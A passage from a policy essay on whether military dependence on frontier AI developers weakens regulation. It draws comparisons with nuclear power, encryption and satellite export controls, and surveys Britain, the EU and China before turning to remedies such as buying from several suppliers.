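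Partial ownership illustrates the problem. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths for the magnets in missiles and aircraft. The deal made the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder. It also guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price, because the Pentagon wanted an American source that could survive Chinese competition. Dependence thus led to both state control and generous treatment. A government that owned part of a frontier developer would likewise have more influence inside the company but would lose money from any rule that reduced the company's sales.

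### Power over military use and power over public safety

The federal government's power over the military use of AI has grown more than its power to protect the public from AI. The Pentagon needed only a memo to demand the "any lawful use" term from every supplier. The D.C. Circuit has since confirmed that the Pentagon may exclude a company for enforcing its own limits, and only a rehearing or the Supreme Court can now reverse that ruling.

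Federal power over public safety grew too, but in a weaker form. The main testing framework is voluntary and focuses on cyber capabilities. The interventions of June 2026 went further by keeping powerful models from civilian customers. One delayed a product from OpenAI even though the Pentagon was coming to rely on the company, so dependence does not always stop officials from holding back a model they consider dangerous. But officials acted case by case, without a published standard, and they can exempt a favoured supplier in the same way. Under a statute such as California's SB 53, a developer cannot bargain for such an exemption.

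The difference arises because the Pentagon benefits directly from better access to a model and can obtain it through its own contracts, whereas a binding safety rule mostly benefits people outside the government and usually needs an act of Congress. Military dependence makes control over access more urgent without making safety rules any easier to pass. The Senate's draft power to block unsafe models would change this if enacted, by giving officials a public safety power strong enough to use against a company that the armed forces needed.

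## What nuclear power, encryption and satellites show

Nuclear power, encryption and commercial satellites are dual-use technologies, with both civilian and military uses. US security agencies had a strong interest in how the government regulated each civilian industry. Officials were lenient with nuclear reactor builders. They restricted encryption until the restrictions began to harm the government. Congress put strict export controls on satellites, and the Pentagon later argued for loosening them.

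### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it. The AEC's most urgent work was producing nuclear weapons. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 opened the technology to private companies and made the AEC responsible for continuing the weapons programme, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock conclude that these duties were incompatible within a single agency, and that the AEC damaged its credibility as a regulator by putting weapons and promotion first.

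The United States had no immediate need for nuclear electricity in 1954. Officials mainly feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian reactors first, and one member of the Atomic Energy Commission spoke of a "nuclear power race". Another member, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" might prevent the industry from getting started.

These priorities affected a decision about safety in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build a reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a more complex design than the reactors engineers knew best. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts said there was not enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. In August the commissioners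 voted three to one to let construction begin, on condition that the applicants settled the safety questions before operating the reactor. One of the three admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily have issued a permit so early, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The AEC also refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan.

The next year Congress limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover for each reactor, far more than any other American industry could buy, but a serious accident might cost much more. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a power station in Illinois unless the government provided extra insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped civilian operators' liability at the combined total of $560 million.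 It also capped nuclear weapons contractors' liability at $500 million, according to *Senate Report 109-99*.

General Electric's threat is a rare example of a supplier openly using its importance to obtain a law. The company threatened to stop building a civilian power station, but not to stop running the plutonium works it operated for the AEC at the time. Its leverage therefore came more from the government's wish for nuclear electricity than from any military need. Finding another supplier would not have helped, because every reactor builder faced the same uninsurable risk.

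The Price-Anderson Act also benefited the public. Accident victims could claim from a guaranteed fund, and Senator Clinton Anderson used the bill to make the AEC publish its safety experts' reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them to get the insurance. The liability cap has lasted much longer than the industry's early difficulties. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the cap at about $16.3 billion per accident in early 2025, and the industry now provides the money. In 2024 Congress extended the act by 40 years, to the end of 2065, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

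### The division of 1974

In the mid-1960s, utilities began ordering many more reactors, and much larger ones. Between 1965 and 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The commission's engineers worried most that a reactor would lose its cooling water and melt. In 1970 and 1971, they tested an emergency cooling system on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the same break that had drained the model, without reaching the core.

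The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that the safety systems in power stations would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and from the congressional committee that supervised the agency. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC feared delays to new licences and a loss of support for its breeder programme, to which it had already diverted money from safety research. The AEC did tighten its rules, which forced some power stations to run at lower temperatures.

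The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed and regulated civilian reactors, which one critic compared to letting a fox guard a henhouse. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that divided the agency, called the AEC's regulatory staff "weak and undernourished". In 1969 the AEC budgeted $239 million for developing and regulating civilian reactors, of which $9 million (3.8%) went to regulation. By 1974 regulation's share had risen to 14%.

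Supporters of nuclear power also wanted a separate regulator, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. President Nixon hoped that a new agency would license reactors faster during the energy crisis. Congress voted to split the Atomic Energy Commission in autumn 1974, and two new agencies replaced it on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, while nuclear weapons and the development of new reactors stayed together under the Energy Research and Development Administration.

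Security also gave Congress a reason to regulate more strictly. Commercial reactors produce plutonium, and the Senate committee heard that terrorists might make a bomb from 44 pounds or less. An internal AEC study had found the existing protection against theft "entirely inadequate". The committee therefore gave protection against theft the same rank as reactor safety in its plan for the new regulator.

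The Atomic Energy Commission's record is weak evidence that military dependence causes leniency, because the armed forces did not need the utilities' reactors. The government owned the plants that made its weapons material. The commission was lenient mainly because it had a duty to make the industry grow and feared losing a race.

### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments, and the United States classed it as a munition. A company needed a State Department licence for each foreign sale, and the department took advice from the NSA. Foreign use of strong encryption made it harder for the NSA to intercept foreign communications, but the agency also protected the US government's own communications, and that was easier if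 Americans used strong encryption.

The export controls on encryption also weakened the products that Americans used. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Many companies sold everyone the weaker product, because making a strong version for home and a weak one for export was expensive and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was inferior.

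The strength of well-designed encryption depends on the length of its key, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key. Under a 1992 deal, companies could get quick approval to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The standard American cipher used a 56-bit key, which would have taken the same computer 2^16 (65,536) times as long, or about 5,500 years. In 1998, a purpose-built machine broke a 56-bit key in less than three days.

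In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly but still let investigators listen in. The chip used an 80-bit key, and federal agencies would each hold part of a copy of every chip's key. The computer scientist Matt Blaze lists the main objections in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. Criminals had little reason to use a system that the government had announced it could read, a thief might break into the store of keys, and the chip was expensive when ordinary software was becoming able to do the same job. The NSA had also designed the cipher in secret. Few customers bought the chip. The government had presented it as voluntary, but the campaign group EPIC reports in *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* that it obtained documents showing that the FBI thought such a system would have to be compulsory.

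The government then relaxed its export rules in stages. In 1996 it moved most encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which controls dual-use goods. It also offered companies two years of easier exports of 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. In September 1998 it dropped that condition. It also allowed stronger encryption for banks, health care and online commerce, according to the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999). A year later it announced that key length would no longer be the main test, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies still had to submit each product for a technical review before exporting it, report many of their sales, and get a licence to sell some products to foreign governments.

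### Did the government's own needs help to end the controls?

In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), John Hamre, the Pentagon's second-in-command, told reporters that defence and intelligence officials had written the first draft of the new encryption policy. He said the Pentagon was the largest organisation operating in cyberspace and needed strong encryption as much as anyone. A year earlier, he had said that 95% of military communications travelled over public networks.

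*Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014) supports much of this. The government has no communications network of its own and relies on private companies' lines. Landau found that the NSA stopped delaying civilian encryption in the mid-1990s, began to help private companies secure their networks, and supported looser export controls later in the decade. Custom equipment was also expensive. The first secure telephone the NSA developed for officials and defence contractors cost $35,000 in the late 1970s. Diffie and Landau write that the armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial products. Manufacturers would put strong encryption in those products only if they could also export them.

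But Hamre had reasons to exaggerate the Pentagon's part. He was answering a news report that the White House had sacrificed national security to please technology companies. A bill to end most of the controls had also passed five House committees and was heading for a vote. Diffie and Landau describe the new policy as a capitulation that kept the administration from losing control through a change in the law. They name other causes, including the growth of the internet, free software that programmers anywhere could modify, free-speech lawsuits and looser rules in Europe. They also suggest that intelligence agencies had lost interest in the government's proposals, which increasingly served the police instead.

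The military's own need is therefore probably a better explanation for why the Pentagon accepted the change than for the timing, which fits the pressure from Congress. The Pentagon still opposed removing the controls completely. Hamre said it would ask for a veto of any bill that abolished the technical review and the reports on exports.

Dependence on commercial products led to weaker regulation of encryption, which probably made the public safer. The export controls had protected American intelligence gathering at the expense of civilians' security. An AI rule can likewise serve the government more than the public, so whether its removal is a loss depends on whom it protects.

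### Commercial satellites

Launching a communications satellite on a foreign rocket can help the rocket's makers build better missiles. Before 1992 the State Department controlled all satellite exports as munitions, according to The Space Review. Presidential decisions in 1992 and 1996 moved communications satellites to the Commerce Department's looser rules. Investigators then found that two manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, had given China expertise useful for missiles after launches on Chinese rockets failed. In 1998 Congress ordered all commercial communications satellites back onto the munitions list by 15 March 1999.

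American manufacturers soon lost market share. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) reported a trade association's estimate that the US share of the world market had fallen from 75% to 45% in nearly two years. Via Satellite (2000), a trade magazine, reported a steeper fall in the American share of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites (those that stay above one point on the equator), from 75% between 1995 and 1999 to 38% in the first seven months of 2000. CSIS gives a lower initial share, 63% of the manufacturing market between 1996 and 1998, and also describes a later decline.

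These figures show that the American share fell, but they differ on how far. The world orders only a few dozen large communications satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could considerably change a share measured over seven months. The trade association also represented companies that wanted looser rules. Worldwide manufacturing revenue fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to less than $10 billion in 1999. That would have reduced American sales in any case, but it does not explain why the American share fell.

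It is harder to show how much of the decline the controls caused. The Space Review says that they contributed significantly but were not the only cause. Its strongest evidence is that Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to American controls and ordered at least six from European and Israeli manufacturers instead. It estimates the loss to the US economy at $1.5 billion to $3 billion. Some of that loss was the intended effect of a law designed to keep technology from China. Lost sales to friendly countries are better evidence of unintended harm, and CSIS notes that some European manufacturers advertised their satellites as free of American controls.

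The armed forces had reason to care, because some of the same companies built military satellites. If a manufacturer loses commercial orders, the Pentagon may have to pay a larger share of the cost of keeping that company's factories and engineers. The Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites, were concerned enough to ask the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to study their suppliers. Their request does not prove that the controls deprived the military of a satellite or made one worse.

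By then the Pentagon was arguing for looser export controls, and Breaking Defense described it as at the forefront of calls for reform. In May 2011 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that commercial communications satellites could, under certain conditions, be removed from the munitions list without endangering national security, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). Their final report, *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (April 2012), extended this conclusion to less powerful Earth observation satellites, according to Law360's *Loosening Satellite Export Controls* (2012).

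Some members of Congress were still cautious. The Space Foundation's *Congressional Hearing Report* (2012) includes a statement that the administration was rewriting the whole munitions list and that Congress needed to examine the changes closely. A law signed in January 2013 let the president move satellites back to the Commerce Department's list but kept the ban on exports to China. The strict controls had lasted almost 14 years, even though they applied to companies that supplied the armed forces.

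### The cases compared

The table adds frontier AI, as it stood in late 2026, to the three older technologies.

| | State's share of demand | Suppliers | Who held regulatory power | Direction of pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | All of the weapons material, but few civilian reactors | Two leading reactor builders | The AEC, which also made weapons and promoted reactors | Towards leniency, to win a race and build an industry | Liability cap in 1957; separate regulator from 1975 |
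| Encryption | Nearly all at first; a small share by the 1990s | Many, including foreign companies and volunteers | The State Department, then the Commerce Department, with advice from the NSA | Towards strict controls, then partly against them | Most controls relaxed between 1996 and 2000 |
| Commercial satellites | Small for commercial models, but the military bought others from the same companies | A few American manufacturers, with European rivals | Congress, which chose the department in charge | Congress towards strict controls; the Pentagon later against them | Strict controls from 1999; return allowed in 2013 |
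| Frontier AI | About 5% of developers' revenue or less | Five to ten American developers | Mainly states for binding safety rules; the White House, the Commerce Department and the NSA for testing | Towards fewer limits on military use; unclear for public safety | Unsettled |

Security needs can weaken regulation even when the state accounts for a small share of demand. The Atomic Energy Commission was lenient with the nuclear power industry, whose main customers were private utilities. But the state's share was also small when Congress tightened the rules on satellites, so this share alone does not predict what a government will do. These three American cases cannot show how often security needs weaken regulation.

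### How well the cases fit frontier AI

As a product, frontier AI resembles encryption more than it resembles nuclear power or satellites. Diffie and Landau observe that commercial encryption equipment worked much the same in a general's office as in a banker's. The same is true of a frontier model, so a rule that makes the civilian product worse also harms the military customer. A cap on the computing power used in training would resemble a limit on encryption key length, and the Pentagon would have a reason to oppose the cap.

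Encryption was much easier to reproduce than a frontier model is. A few capable programmers in any country could write a strong encryption program, so American controls lost much of their effect once foreign products were available. Few companies can afford to train a competitor to the best AI models, so a government could keep strict rules on frontier developers for longer before customers could find an equally good product abroad. Open-weight models are the exception, because people abroad can keep using and modifying them whatever the developer's government decides.

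The reviews of encryption also resemble the current testing of AI. Under the rules of January 2000, a company submitted its product to the government and could usually export it if the government hadn't responded within 30 days. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 has a similar 30-day window. Officials dropped the encryption limits that hurt American companies but kept the review, which was useful to the security agencies. They could do the same with AI by dropping rules that protect the public and keeping their own early access to models.

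Exempting military use from a rule may not keep the rule from harming the armed forces. The export controls on satellites did not stop the Pentagon from buying American ones, so any harm to the armed forces came through the manufacturers' lost commercial sales. Frontier developers depend even more on civilian customers. Even if a law let the Pentagon use every model without delay, a developer could argue, much as Ellen Lord did for Qualcomm, that lost civilian revenue would weaken its next model. Officials should then ask how much revenue the rule would cost the developer and how much training that money would have paid for.

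The satellite industry's losses accumulated over years, and Congress did not act on them for more than a decade. AI developers release new models every few months, so officials might see the effects of a harmful rule sooner and come under pressure to change it. They might also have less time to find out whether the rule was to blame.

Nuclear power differs from AI as a market but is a closer comparison for the design of a regulator. The NSA both uses frontier models and takes part in testing them, so it combines two roles, as the AEC did. But the NSA has no legal duty to promote the AI industry and cannot license models, so it has less reason and less power than the AEC had to approve a product against its experts' advice.

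The Price-Anderson Act, which limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, is a more direct warning. If insurers refused to cover the worst harm an AI model might cause, all the developers could ask Congress for a similar limit. They would not have to coordinate a threat, because each would have the same problem, and they could cite their military work, an argument General Electric did not use in 1957. If Congress agreed, then judging by the nuclear cap, the limit could remain long after the industry had become rich enough to do without it.

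The liability cap, the encryption rules and the satellite controls each applied to a whole industry, so the government could not have avoided their effects by changing suppliers. The Pentagon's fairly quick replacement of Claude therefore does not show that these comparisons are too pessimistic.

Fear of a rival country affected the regulation of nuclear power and satellites at least as much as the military's need for the products did. Officials regulated the nuclear industry lightly because they feared that the Soviet Union would build reactors first. Congress feared that China would obtain American missile technology, so it imposed rules on satellites that cost American manufacturers sales. Concern about China could either weaken or strengthen AI regulation. It is more likely to weaken rules that slow American developers down, and to strengthen rules that keep their models out of Chinese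 hands.

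## Europe, Britain and China: dependence under other governments

The United States can both command and regulate the companies that supply its armed forces with AI. A European government can regulate what those companies sell in Europe, but it cannot use the Defense Production Act to make them keep supplying it. The United States can also use export controls to stop an American developer from serving foreign customers.

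A strict European rule could therefore leave an army without its supplier. The company might leave the market because the rule was too expensive to follow, or the US government might retaliate on its behalf. But European officials may be stricter with an American developer because they have less reason to protect its profits. In the Qualcomm case, the Pentagon worried that lost income would let Huawei overtake a leading American company. A French or German regulator has no national champion to protect when the company is American.

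### NATO's purchase of Maven

On 25 March 2025 NATO's communications agency bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the system uses large language models and other AI for intelligence, targeting and planning. The purchase took six months, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. Member states agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition, and nine of them were already using Maven, an official told Janes. The allies went ahead during disputes over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance, as Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted.

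NATO does not regulate AI companies, so its dependence on Maven could affect regulation only through its members. They had new reason to worry about American suppliers in October 2026, when Ukraine reported restrictions on its use of Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered the drones that intercept Russian attacks. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and American and Ukrainian officials gave conflicting explanations. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because President Trump had demanded that Ukraine stop striking Russian oil refineries.

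Palantir's head of European business, Louis Mosley, told Reuters that Maven has no "kill switch" and that neither the company nor the US government can turn it off. Mosley had a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Software on a customer's own computers keeps running, as Claude did at the Pentagon, whereas a satellite terminal needs continuous service from its operator. The US government could still block updates or new models, but European forces would have time to find a replacement.

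Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Mosley replied that customers can run the system without Palantir's staff.

### Britain's contract with Palantir

Britain has gone much further. In September 2025 it agreed with Palantir that the company would run its European defence business from Britain, and the Ministry of Defence gave Google a £400 million contract for a secure cloud. That December the ministry announced that it would award Palantir a three-year agreement worth £240.6 million without a competition.

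British law allows such an award only on limited grounds, so the Ministry of Defence had to explain why it could not easily switch suppliers. It wrote in its *Transparency Notice* (2025) that a new supplier would have to rebuild the software underlying the ministry's data analysis. The ministry would then have to get the replacement accredited at the required security levels and retrain its staff. It expected the change to disrupt current military operations and make it harder to work with NATO allies. The defence minister Luke Pollard later told Parliament that there were "no reasonable alternatives", according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*.

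These are the same switching costs that the Pentagon faced with Claude, but here they gave the government a legal reason not to hold a competition that would otherwise have been required. The ministry had an incentive to stress them, because without them the award would have been unlawful. Each new contract can also add to the data and training built around Palantir's software, which strengthens the case for awarding the next one without competition.

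Palantir has also influenced how the ministry buys software. In *Revealed*, Amin and Geoghegan (2026) cite documents they obtained showing that the company led a private review of the ministry's software purchasing. The review, which Mosley presented to Pollard in February 2026, advised the ministry to ask for fewer documents, check new deals less strictly and enlarge existing contracts without inviting rival bids. The ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright, and later reported significant progress on implementing the proposals.

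*MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reported that the ministry also failed to publish the £240 million contract within the 90 days the law allows, and blamed an administrative error. These episodes are good evidence that a supplier the military finds hard to replace can face weaker purchasing rules, but much weaker evidence about public regulation, since none of the rules involved protects civilians from dangerous AI. Palantir is also an integrator, so a British law on frontier developers would affect it mainly through the models it uses.

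### Why Britain has no frontier AI law

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, cited fear of losing access to AI models as a reason not to regulate. He told the BBC that the challenge would be if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government instead wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international standards before it writes its own law.

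Officials rarely admit to this kind of self-restraint in public. But Reynolds was talking about access for the whole country and didn't mention the armed forces. A government could have the same worry even if its military used no AI. His remarks support the claim that industry-wide dependence discourages regulation, but they don't show that military dependence does.

The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and American developers voluntarily give it early access. Constantin relays a report in *The Guardian* that officials at the institute fear a new regulator could lead developers to withdraw that access. If the fear is justified, Britain's ability to find dangers in a model depends on the goodwill of the company that made it. A legal duty to submit models would remove the need for goodwill, but only if the company still thought the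 British market worth entering.

Not all security officials favour leniency. Shortly before Reynolds spoke, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become normal. In October the government had proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI developers anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticises the amendment as too broad and rushed. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the amendment could bring the model's developer under the bill as a critical supplier. Britain's dependence on foreign models gave ministers a reason to seek more power over developers, because an attacker could exploit a flaw in a model that runs inside British infrastructure.

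Smith fears that such powers would delay Britain's access, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The EU has a binding AI law and Britain does not, so even if the AI Act caused the whole difference, it affected about four releases in a hundred. Data protection and other laws may account for some of those. On these figures, Reynolds may be overestimating the risk, although a duty to pass a test before release would be stricter than anything in the AI Act and could cause more delays. The figures also concern public releases, and a developer that kept a product from British consumers could still sell it to the Ministry of Defence.

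### American pressure on European rules

JD Vance drew the best-known link between defence and European regulation in September 2024, while he was a senator running for vice president. In an interview with the YouTube host Shawn Ryan, he complained that a European official had threatened to arrest Musk for giving Trump a platform on X, Musk's social network. Mediaite's *JD Vance Says U.S. Support For NATO Should Be Linked to EU* points out that no EU official had made such a threat. Vance suggested that American support for NATO should depend on Europe's respect for free speech, because "American power comes with certain strings attached".

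Vance was not yet in office when he made that remark, and he was talking about social media. As vice president, he criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but he did not make NATO's protection conditional on changing it. His earlier remark still matters to a European government considering an AI law, because it suggests that such a law could put American military protection at risk. An army might find a substitute for an American model, but Europe would find it much harder to replace American troops and nuclear weapons.

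The Trump administration has more often used trade as a threat. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. That November the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European ministers that the United States could lower its steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules. Britain faces similar demands. According to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), talks on a technology agreement between the two countries have stalled over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. The US government has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

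In the known cases, European governments have shown both resistance and caution in the face of American pressure. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had clashed with Musk, and four campaigners from entering the country. This was a serious diplomatic step, but it did not affect Europe's defence. Britain's talks remained stalled in October 2026, partly because it had not accepted the American demands. Threats may still have discouraged governments from proposing other rules.

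### The state of the EU's AI Act

The duties the EU places on developers of general-purpose models have survived this pressure so far, and the Commission's power to fine developers took effect on schedule. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. None of these companies had to give up its military customers to comply.

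The EU delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready and that it wanted to reduce companies' costs. It did not cite military need. The act already exempts purely military systems, so the armed forces had little to gain from the delay.

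American officials had been demanding looser digital rules for months by then, but the timing does not prove that they caused the delay. European companies also wanted a delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 firms, including Mistral and the aircraft maker Airbus, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. When the Commission has proposed looser rules for defence reasons, it has said so. In June 2025 it proposed faster permits for arms factories and easier military exemptions from the EU's chemicals law, and justified both by the need to rearm.

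### Mistral and other European suppliers

Some European governments would rather accept a weaker product than rely on Palantir. Germany's shortlist for a military data platform excludes the company. A person familiar with the plans told Reuters that the candidates could not match Palantir but should achieve about 80% of what Germany needs within a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. France is building a platform called Arcadia with several suppliers and hopes to have a version ready for field use by mid-2027. The Netherlands wants to replace its Palantir software within two years. In November 2026, the German company Helsing launched a rival to Maven that runs on customers' own servers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Helsing Clarity aims to 'connect what is seen to what is struck'*).

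Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called this turn away from American technology reckless (Oren, 2026, *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*). Karp has an obvious commercial interest, but some government and military officials also say that no European company yet matches Palantir's scale and experience. A country that accepts 80% of the performance works with less capable technology every day, in exchange for protection against a cut-off that may never happen.

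These platforms also need language models, and Mistral is Europe's leading developer of them. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets all its services, and several public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, use Mistral's models and software. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement, and the models run on French infrastructure. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, so France could keep using those even if the company failed or was sold. But Mistral trains on chips from the American company Nvidia, so France still needs American exports to get better models.

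A government that buys from a national company doesn't have to fear a foreign cut-off, but it gains a new reason to regulate that company leniently. France can command Mistral in ways it could never command OpenAI, but it also wants Mistral to grow. If an EU rule made training more expensive, French officials could argue that it would harm both an important employer and the army's supplier. Replacing Mistral would be harder than switching was for the Pentagon, which had three other American developers to choose from. France has no second domestic developer of similar standing, and turning to OpenAI or Google would bring back the foreign dependence it wanted to avoid.

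France was already protecting Mistral before the army relied on it. In November 2023, during the final talks on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead, but the act still included binding duties. Mistral was also lobbying for lighter rules, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it. The three governments were mainly worried about Europe's ability to compete with American developers. Mistral's defence agreement came two years later, so industrial ambition explains their position better than military need.

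The EU's division of powers limits what France can do for its supplier, Mistral. The Commission, which has no army, enforces the duties on general-purpose models. The French defence minister can ask it to be lenient with Mistral but cannot order it to, and France cannot waive the fines. France has more influence when member states negotiate a new law, so favouritism is more likely to appear in the text of the rules than in their enforcement.

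### China's control of its developers

China's government has far more power over its AI companies than any Western government has over its own. CEPA's Elly Rostoum writes that Chinese law requires firms to support state objectives. The National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, obliges every organisation to assist the state's intelligence work. The Communist Party also has branches inside large private companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists other means of control, including cybersecurity reviews, allocation of computing power, and partnerships with state-owned companies. The government therefore has little need to take over a developer.

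The Chinese armed forces buy AI from commercial suppliers as well as from state arms companies. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen military tenders from that year mentioning models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer. The Cairo Review, however, finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. Both accounts can be true, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and a military contractor can download them and build a product without the company's help.

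China nevertheless regulates public AI services more strictly than the United States does. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Companies must keep the chatbot's answers in line with "core socialist values". Under official technical guidance, they should test a model with at least 2,000 questions and make sure it refuses at least 95% of those it should not answer. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025. The rules do not cover organisations that use AI without offering it to the public in China, so the armed forces can use a model that would be illegal in a public app.

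A government can therefore want commercial AI for its military and still strictly regulate the civilian product. It can exempt its own use, as the EU does. It also doesn't have to trade leniency for cooperation, because it can demand cooperation. This fits the view that a state with enough power over its suppliers doesn't need to fear them.

But the Chinese rules protect both the public and the party's control of information. The government would lose something it values if it relaxed them, whereas a rule against catastrophic accidents mostly benefits people outside the government. China's strictness about chatbots is therefore poor evidence that it would accept a safety rule that slowed the training of models its military wanted. The military also appears to have only shallow ties with the leading labs, so China is weak evidence of how deep dependence would affect regulation.

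Even China has softened its AI rules to help the industry. The first draft of its 2023 rules, published in April, would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version required them only to take effective measures to improve its quality, and added support for innovation. Officials wanted economic growth, and there is no sign that the armed forces asked for the change.

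According to the Cairo Review, Beijing can order a developer to cooperate, but if it controls the company too tightly, the best researchers may leave and new models may arrive more slowly. Lindblom made the same point about market economies, where governments have to encourage investment because they cannot order it. A government can use its power to keep a good model that its army already has. But if the army needs a better one every few months, the government still has a reason to keep the developer willing and productive, even if the law allows it to compel cooperation.

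## Ways to keep suppliers replaceable and regulators independent

Proposals for limiting the effects of military dependence reduce different factors in a rule's defence cost, w × p × L × T. Good substitutes reduce the monthly loss (L) and the time until a replacement works (T). Waivers and continuity plans reduce the chance that a rule interrupts military supply (p), and an independent regulator gives the military's loss less weight (w).

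| Remedy | Term it lowers | Does it help if a rule stops every frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Several accredited suppliers | T | No |
| Common interfaces and rollback rights | T, and L if staff have a fallback | Only if a substitute exists outside the industry |
| Open-weight models on government computers | T and L | Yes, as far as their quality allows |
| Models the government trains | T and L | Yes, but they may defeat the purpose of a pause |
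| Regulator with no purchasing role | w | Yes |
| Published, temporary waivers | p | Yes, except for rules on training |
| Continuity plans | p and L | Yes, for models the military already has |

### Several suppliers and a competitive market

Buying from several developers became official American policy in 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies.

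In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department had already announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks and promised a design that "prevents AI vendor lock". A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were under contract and others were still settling details.

If OpenAI's model failed, the Pentagon would have about two close substitutes among its seven other suppliers. Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also train frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly host models for others, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. The seventh, Reflection, is a start-up that makes open-source AI, according to DW.

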